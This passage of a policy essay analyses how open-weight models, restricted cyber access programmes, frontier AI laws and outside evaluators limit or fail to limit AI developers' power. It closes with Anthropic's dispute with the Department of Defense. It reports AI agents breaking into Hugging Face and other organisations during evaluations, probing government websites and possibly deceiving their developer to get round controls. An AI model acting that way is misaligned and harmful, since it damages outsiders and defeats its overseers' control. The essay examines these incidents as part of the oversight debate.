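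Meta's own practice partly supports its critics' case. When it released Muse Spark Open, it kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance as reasons it generally does not open its most advanced technology. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). But in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg rewrote Facebook's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the Oversight Board he had created to judge such matters. She argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

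Stanger's own case, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is openly republican. She thinks a few companies are writing a constitution for public life, and she dismisses their good intentions much as republicans dismiss a kind master's: "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship". She notes that owning the hardware isn't enough, because a company that can revise an AI agent's permissions still controls the agent, even on someone's own laptop. She wants operators to be unable to read what users do, and users to be able to take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can with a phone number. She proposes that public libraries and other local bodies run small AI systems under charters that expire unless the community renews them. She estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

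She makes an exception to open release for the most dangerous capabilities, whose users would have to prove who and where they are. That requirement is impossible to enforce once the weights are public. Somebody would also have to decide who passes, so her plan needs the same fixed rules and right of appeal as gun permits. It would also leave local libraries dependent on companies to supply a large model, since they could hardly train one from scratch. Her main evidence from Taiwan and Kentucky concerns residents deliberating about public policy, which is quite different from a town running its own AI.

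*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) tries to apply Pettit's theory more directly, and argues for giving users power over the algorithms that choose the adverts and social media posts they see. Hamilton imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that adverts on other devices will give away the surprise. The example is weak because Pettit's definition requires interference to be more or less intentional, and the adverts would spoil the surprise by accident. His other examples are better, such as executives who can promote or bury political posts without answering to anyone affected. Hamilton recommends that platforms explain their recommendations and let users override them.

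Hamilton also makes the best objection to relying on such measures. Someone who leaves a platform, or takes full control of her own feed, is still governed by politicians elected by people whose feeds the company controls. He therefore thinks political institutions matter more, including some that cross national borders. His argument applies equally to open models, because running one at home gives a person no say over what a company shows her neighbours.

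### Competition between suppliers

Open models give customers an alternative to closed ones, as a second employer gives a worker an alternative to the first. Suppose a closed model is worth 1,500 a month to a clinic, while an open model is worth 1,200 and costs 400 to run, for a net value of 800. The clinic will then pay up to 700 a month for the closed model, because above that price it would be better off switching.

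| Situation | What the clinic would have left if it switched | Most the closed supplier can charge |
|---|---|---|
| No open model exists | 0 | 1,500 |
| The clinic can run an open model | 800 | 700 |
| Competing hosts halve the running cost | 1,000 | 500 |
| Switching loses the clinic's saved history, worth 300 a month | 500 | 1,000 |
| Open models fall behind, and the one available is worth only 800 | 400 | 1,100 |

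The clinic benefits even if it never switches. The Manhattan Institute says the situation in the third row already exists. Because the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. The fourth row shows why Stanger cares so much about letting people take their history with them.

Open models can cost much less per task than closed ones. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks that both always solved. It calculated that, at advertised prices, Claude cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks for which an older Claude model cost $12.50. These were cyber tasks, so attackers also benefit from the lower prices.

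The last row shows the main danger for customers, which is that no developer has to keep publishing open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that most of the capable open models are Chinese, so users outside China depend on decisions by companies under the Chinese government's control. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. This would make publication an obligation, but it would also let the largest companies cooperate more closely, and Galbraith's critics would ask who gains from that.

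### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single score, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025, so the gap had stayed about the same.

A four-month lag between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. Epoch's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. These scores are approximate, and the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from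 about 148 to 159.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber attack, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested two open models on 70 separate tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was released, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag in sustained attacks was probably longer than AISI's range suggests.

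Later results do not show the gap closing. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3 to estimate the cyber lag at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this estimate doesn't prove that the lag has grown since July. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up with closed ones in every area.

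An open model that lags behind the newest closed ones is probably good enough for a user who wants a contract translated. The lag matters much more when the user and the developer of a closed model are opponents, because the developer has the newer model and far more computers to run it on. The developer may also have a better model that it hasn't released, which estimates of the lag wouldn't count. A state can download the same open model as its citizens, but equal access to the weights doesn't make them equally powerful, because the state can run it on a larger scale. For example, a government might use 10,000 copies to search a campaign group's software for flaws while the group uses two copies to repair it.

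Still, an open model can help the weaker side defend itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more engineers who understand AI than a hospital does. But resisting an attack is only part of what reciprocal power requires, and there is no evidence in this case that Hugging Face could have used an open model to punish OpenAI for the attack.

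### Using the interval to prepare

Attackers with open models face the same lag, so defenders have some time to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, based a policy proposal on this lag in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argued that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, so keeping an ability scarce would require increasingly intrusive control over who has computers and what they do with them. She preferred to treat the first appearance of a dangerous ability as a warning and to use the time before it spreads, which she called the "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

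How much defenders can do in that time depends on what they have to repair. If organisations fixed half of their remaining known flaws every 55 days, the pace Verizon estimates, about 22% would remain after four months and 7% after seven, so three extra months would help a lot. But in practice, the last repairs are usually the slowest, and some old machines never get them.

Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was and users may not receive the new version for days or weeks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, the interval that matters is the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and a lag of several months between open and closed models does not change that interval.

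Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that restricting models is hard to enforce and makes society depend on a few suppliers, whose failures would affect everyone. They also doubted that a model can detect misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter has more information. They therefore wanted defences mainly where attacks arrive. Such defences would help whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen closed one or no AI at all.

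Their argument is persuasive for fraud and most cyber attacks, but much weaker for epidemics. Nobody can fit air filters in most of the world's schools in seven months, so Toner's buffer would be too short unless the work began long before the warning. Until defences are in place, developers should therefore hold back models that would substantially help someone make a dangerous virus, even if this leaves developers with more power than republicans would like.

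Removing the dangerous knowledge might reduce that conflict. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model then resisted learning the material even after substantial further training on such texts, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. It was also far smaller than today's leading models.

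The buffer also has a political drawback. While defenders prepare, only the developer and those it chooses to share with have the new ability. A longer lag gives people more time to protect themselves from criminals, but it also prolongs the developer's advantage over everyone else.

### Which kinds of domination open models reduce

Open models most clearly reduce a supplier's power over its customers. If a newspaper can run a good enough model on its own computers, an AI company has much less power to threaten it with losing access, having its files read or paying triple the price. Open models also protect a country that fears losing access to foreign AI, provided it has enough chips to run them. This protection is strongest when several developers keep publishing models and customers can move their data.

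Open models do much less to limit a frontier developer's power over the public. The developer can still automate jobs, influence politics or find flaws in other people's software with a better model than the public has. Customers may reduce its income by leaving, but a developer with other sources of money may not need them, and the people its systems harm may not be customers.

Openly released models have a mixed effect on the state's power over individuals. If a dissident runs a model on her own computer, the government can't cut off her access by giving orders to a company abroad, and no company has records of her questions to hand over. But the government can still seize the computer, and it can use open models itself to monitor her and everyone she knows.

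Open models can also increase domination by private attackers, for the same reasons that cyber and biological weapons can. Victims may never have used AI, so a right to download the same model does little to make up for the harm.

Open models can even strengthen the customers who most need restraining. A company that supplies a closed model can refuse to let an employer use it to identify union organisers, or a police force use it to track peaceful protesters. That refusal depends on the company's discretion, which republicans distrust, but it may be the only obstacle. Open models remove it because the employer and the police don't need the company's permission.

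## Restricted AI models and the laws that bind their developers

The developer of a closed model can refuse any customer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used this power to keep their strongest cyber capabilities from most of their customers. This denies attackers the best tools, but it makes everyone else depend on the developer's judgement. Republican theorists could accept this dependence only if someone outside the company can punish it for abusing its position.

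### Who got the models and who chose them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

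Anthropic chose the launch partners. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in the company or agreed to. They also run a large part of the world's software, so anyone else making the selection would probably have included them. But an organisation that Anthropic left out had no independent body to complain to.

Anthropic has since published criteria for access. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has three levels. Individuals and organisations that defend systems can apply for the lowest and should hear within two days. Organisations that test defences by attacking them can apply for the second, for up to 75 users, if they have evidence such as a professional accreditation. The third, for up to 25 users, covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants it refuses can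 reapply after a week, but Anthropic makes that decision too. It can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI restricted one capability rather than a whole model. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, which means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to customers approved for a wider programme, Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's help page, the company was still working on access for Daybreak Blue customers in late November, and Astra refused fewer requests only for customers in the more selective Daybreak Red.

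OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cyber security more broadly. If it turns someone down, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it, though its website sometimes offers another attempt. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user says they lost approved access through OpenAI's error and were then found ineligible. Nobody has confirmed the details, but the company's help page acknowledges such an error and warns those affected that reapplying may not restore their access.

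Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks to banks' checks on their customers, and wonders whether their purpose is safety or protection from lawsuits. Unlike Anthropic, banks are required by law to check their customers, and public supervisors examine how they do it. Anthropic has gone some way towards the fixed rules that gun permits also need, but neither company's published procedure includes an independent appeal.

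The US government can also restrict access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page covering the model's releases up to November 2026, an earlier version became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved this and lifted export controls. The government can therefore restrain Anthropic, but customers had no more say in the government's decision than in Anthropic's. Anthropic now also sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

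### Rules a developer writes for itself

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause developing more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace. This argument is reasonable and resembles Hobbes's point about distrust. But the pledge was supposed to restrain Anthropic when pausing was against its interests. The company could remove the pledge for that very reason, and nobody outside it could have prevented this.

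In August 2026, Anthropic nevertheless halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Republican theorists can praise the pause while pointing out that Anthropic, like the kind master, was free to act otherwise. Publishing a policy reduces a developer's impunity a little, as a code of honour does, because employees and journalists can object when the developer breaks or weakens the policy.

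OpenAI's "Critical" rating is also defined in a policy the company wrote itself. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. In September, it concluded that Astra had, and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI ran or commissioned the tests and judged the safeguards itself. Its judgement may have been right, but its policy did not require any outsider to agree.

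### What the laws add

Four laws set penalties for developers of the most powerful models: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states. The laws identify powerful models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them.

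| Law | In force | Who has the main duties | Who can seek a fine | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
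| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

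Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would gain $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it has promised. The highest EU fine would be $600 million, so the developer would hold back if it thought the chance of paying that fine was above one in twelve. In New York, a first fine would be at most $1 million, so the developer would still gain $49 million even if it were certain to pay. It would take 18 violations, each fined at the highest rate, to cancel the gain.

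New York's fines were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers also no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The final law omits the original bill's ban on releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

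#### Whether the developer can change the rule

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Act makes the company's own promises enforceable, which is an improvement on a voluntary policy. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a law like this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

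The developer may also be the first to interpret its framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had not meant to require those safeguards for such a model. The group could not sue, because the California law allows only the attorney general to do so.

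In New York, too, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The state's new AI office must review the incidents that developers report, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The law doesn't take away people's existing rights, so someone harmed by a model could still sue the developer for negligence, but not for breaking its own framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including material the developer has kept from the public, though the developer can forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

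The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so even a careful auditor could give a good report to a company with weak standards. Illinois also protects employees who tell the state about a specific and substantial danger. These employees may know more about the company's risks than an auditor who visits once a year.

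Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed different rules for outside checks on AI developers. Under the original version of SB 813, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A developer could decide whether to apply and which organisation to use, so it might look for the most lenient one. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would restrain auditors more than developers, but audits are of little use if nobody can check the auditors.

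The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to dangers, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it. Developers draw up their own safety measures, but the Commission can reject them as inadequate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the Commission's fines.

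On paper, this is close to Pettit's idea of constitutional provision, since the Commission can punish the developer and a court can restrain the Commission. The Commission may still hesitate to withdraw a model that European hospitals and companies rely on. The US government has also threatened tariffs in retaliation for European rules for American technology companies.

### What the 2026 incidents cost

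In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents give some idea of what a developer risks when its systems harm outsiders.

California's law was the only one of the three state laws already in force. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which New York and Illinois define in nearly the same way. Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Nobody reported deaths or injuries at Hugging Face, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The attack could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could dispute each part of that description. The law may therefore not require a developer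 to report a break-in at another company.

Other laws may also be hard to apply to AI developers. The main American law against hacking applies to people who access a computer intentionally, and a developer could argue that nobody at the company intended its agents to break in.

The official actions known by early October were investigations. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face attack in September, but a senator cannot fine a company. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can fine a company that later breaks an order.

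OpenAI nonetheless says that securing its research systems after the incidents caused "great cost and delays". It paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run only on 28 August. In September, after disclosing that agents had also probed US government websites, it paused training of its latest models again. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November, however, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra.

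OpenAI probably made these pauses partly because it feared lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. But it still decided what to pause and when it was safe to continue. Hugging Face, which had suffered the attack, had no part in those decisions.

### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Five days later, he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

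The risk of angering a president who can influence government contracts and export permits may deter a company from breaking the accord more than a $1 million fine would. But the president could ignore a breach by a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one that had complied. If officials can punish at will, the accord exposes developers to arbitrary power without reliably protecting the public. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows that such pressure is a real possibility.

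Another voluntary plan would place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An evaluator who works with a model before its release may find problems that a yearly audit would miss. Outsiders had already been useful after the Hugging Face attack, when the research group METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

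The plan's value depends on what the evaluators can do with what they find. They will hesitate to criticise a company that can end their contract. If they may not publish without permission, the public won't know what they have seen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a stronger arrangement, in which it posts its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant, pays them and limits how long they stay so that they don't become too close to the staff. It can also order a plant to shut down. AI evaluators would be much harder to ignore if a public body employed them this way, or if the company at least had to delay a release until it had published their objections.

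### Regulatory capture and established companies

George Stigler, an economist who criticised Galbraith, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The few companies that gain from a favourable rule can organise more easily than the millions of people who each lose a little from it. Regulators who also depend on those companies for information and future jobs may come to serve them instead of restraining them.

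The RAISE Act partly supports this view. New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for much lower penalties in the negotiations. She may have wanted a law that matched California's, so this doesn't prove that the industry captured her. But AI investors were also putting pressure on legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Alex Bores, the law's sponsor, its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. These donations may partly offset each other, but most people affected by AI have no comparable fund.

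A captured legislature can also pass a law that appears to restrict developers but protects them from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would write its own protocol, and people harmed by its carelessness could lose their right to compensation.

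Developers could capture their regulators, which is a reason to design regulation carefully, but without regulation they would already have the freedom that capture would give them. Having several enforcers helps because a company would have to win over the European Commission and several state attorneys general. But New York and Illinois both let developers meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal rule, so weak enforcement of that rule could undermine both states' laws. According to the National Law Review, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. Letting injured people sue when a developer violates its framework would add enforcers who are much harder to capture, though it would also encourage some weak lawsuits.

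Critics such as Jeremy Howard fear that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition, because the cost of complying is partly fixed and so weighs more on smaller companies. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on them, while one with $20 billion spends 0.025%. The state laws avoid much of this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from their heaviest duties. They also don't require a real licence. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they operate in New York, but the office that receives it can't refuse permission because a model is dangerous.

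The exemption creates a gap because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with billions from investors and no product could train a very powerful model. If it released the model, it would have to publish basic information and report critical incidents in New York, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover such a company and still exempt most small ones.

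A true licence would restrain developers more, because an agency could block a release, but it would also give the agency power over which companies may compete. Clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to a court would reduce that danger, though companies that can afford years of negotiation with regulators would still have an advantage.

Developers can also entrench themselves by restricting who can use their models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A company that decides which customers are safe to sell to has reason to keep a profitable capability scarce and to approve the customers who will pay most for it. An independent body could hear appeals from customers the company refuses, even if no government licensed the model.

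## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

A developer that controls how customers may use its model can also refuse a government. In 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for two purposes. The department responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal work.

### From the contract to the blacklist

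American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Google, OpenAI and xAI won parallel contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

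In autumn 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

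Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, from 2010 and 2018. Anthropic (2026) petitioned against the designation under the 2018 law, noting that it took effect immediately and would last until Hegseth changed or ended it in writing.

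The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Who should decide what the military may do

The department's best argument is that an elected government should decide how to use lawful force, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Republican political theorists should take this seriously, because an army that needed a supplier's permission for its operations would be subject to that supplier's will. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Waiting for an exception in the middle of an operation could get people killed.

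In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if it depends on a product whose supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The department also denied wanting the forbidden uses. According to the radio station WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. A buyer may reasonably reject a limit it never intends to cross if the seller will decide what the limit means, and "mass surveillance" has no settled definition. The department's refusal to sign may therefore have been reasonable, even though its denial makes the refusal look suspicious.

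Anthropic's best argument is that the law leaves dangerous uses open. Amodei told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told Senator Ron Wyden that it used location data that brokers sold, including data on Americans, and did not think it needed a warrant. Human analysts can follow only a few people this way, whereas AI might follow millions.

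The law on autonomous weapons is also weak. The department's main rule, a directive it revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. If the department had promised only to use Claude lawfully, it could therefore have done whatever its own lawyers approved. Amodei also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and Anthropic, as its developer, was in a good position to judge that.

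The company also claimed the right not to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This answers much of the complaint about a veto, because a supplier that leaves has no control over the customer's operations. Anthropic also could not have enforced its terms by technical means, because it could not see what the department asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model the department had installed.

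The department therefore had a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic had good reason not to object. Neither reason justifies forbidding military suppliers from buying Claude for unrelated work, such as accounting at a company that sells boots to the army.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had provided different routes for challenging the two designations. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law did not apply, because it concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage.

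The Justice Department argued that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its views, according to the Jerusalem Post. Lin was unconvinced because the terms had been in force for two years while officials praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Defense Department free to stop buying Claude.

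The case under the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

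On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Congress had worded the 2018 law more broadly, to cover the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the two judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

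The majority was right that a model which refuses an order can ruin a mission whatever its developer intended. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so by this reasoning the department could probably designate any of them. The evidence of danger was also thin. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to send updates. Yet the evidence before Lin was that the department tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

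The two rulings leave Anthropic free of the wider ban but still excluded from defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the designation under the 2018 law as binding. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed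 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A check the company could drop

Republican political theorists would judge whether Anthropic's refusal protects against domination by asking who could interfere with whom, what would deter that interference, and who restrains those who deter it.

The department could interfere with the Americans it might watch and the people its weapons might kill. It could also interfere with Anthropic far more severely than Anthropic could interfere with it. The company could withhold its next model, or sue if it discovered that the department had broken a term. The department could do much more than cancel a contract worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

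Anthropic's refusal could deter the department only by making the forbidden uses more expensive. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the department, the next best model is worth 90, and switching costs 15. Losing Claude would then leave the department 25 worse off, so it would switch if freedom from the restrictions were worth more than 25 to it. If every supplier refused, the department would lose the full 100.

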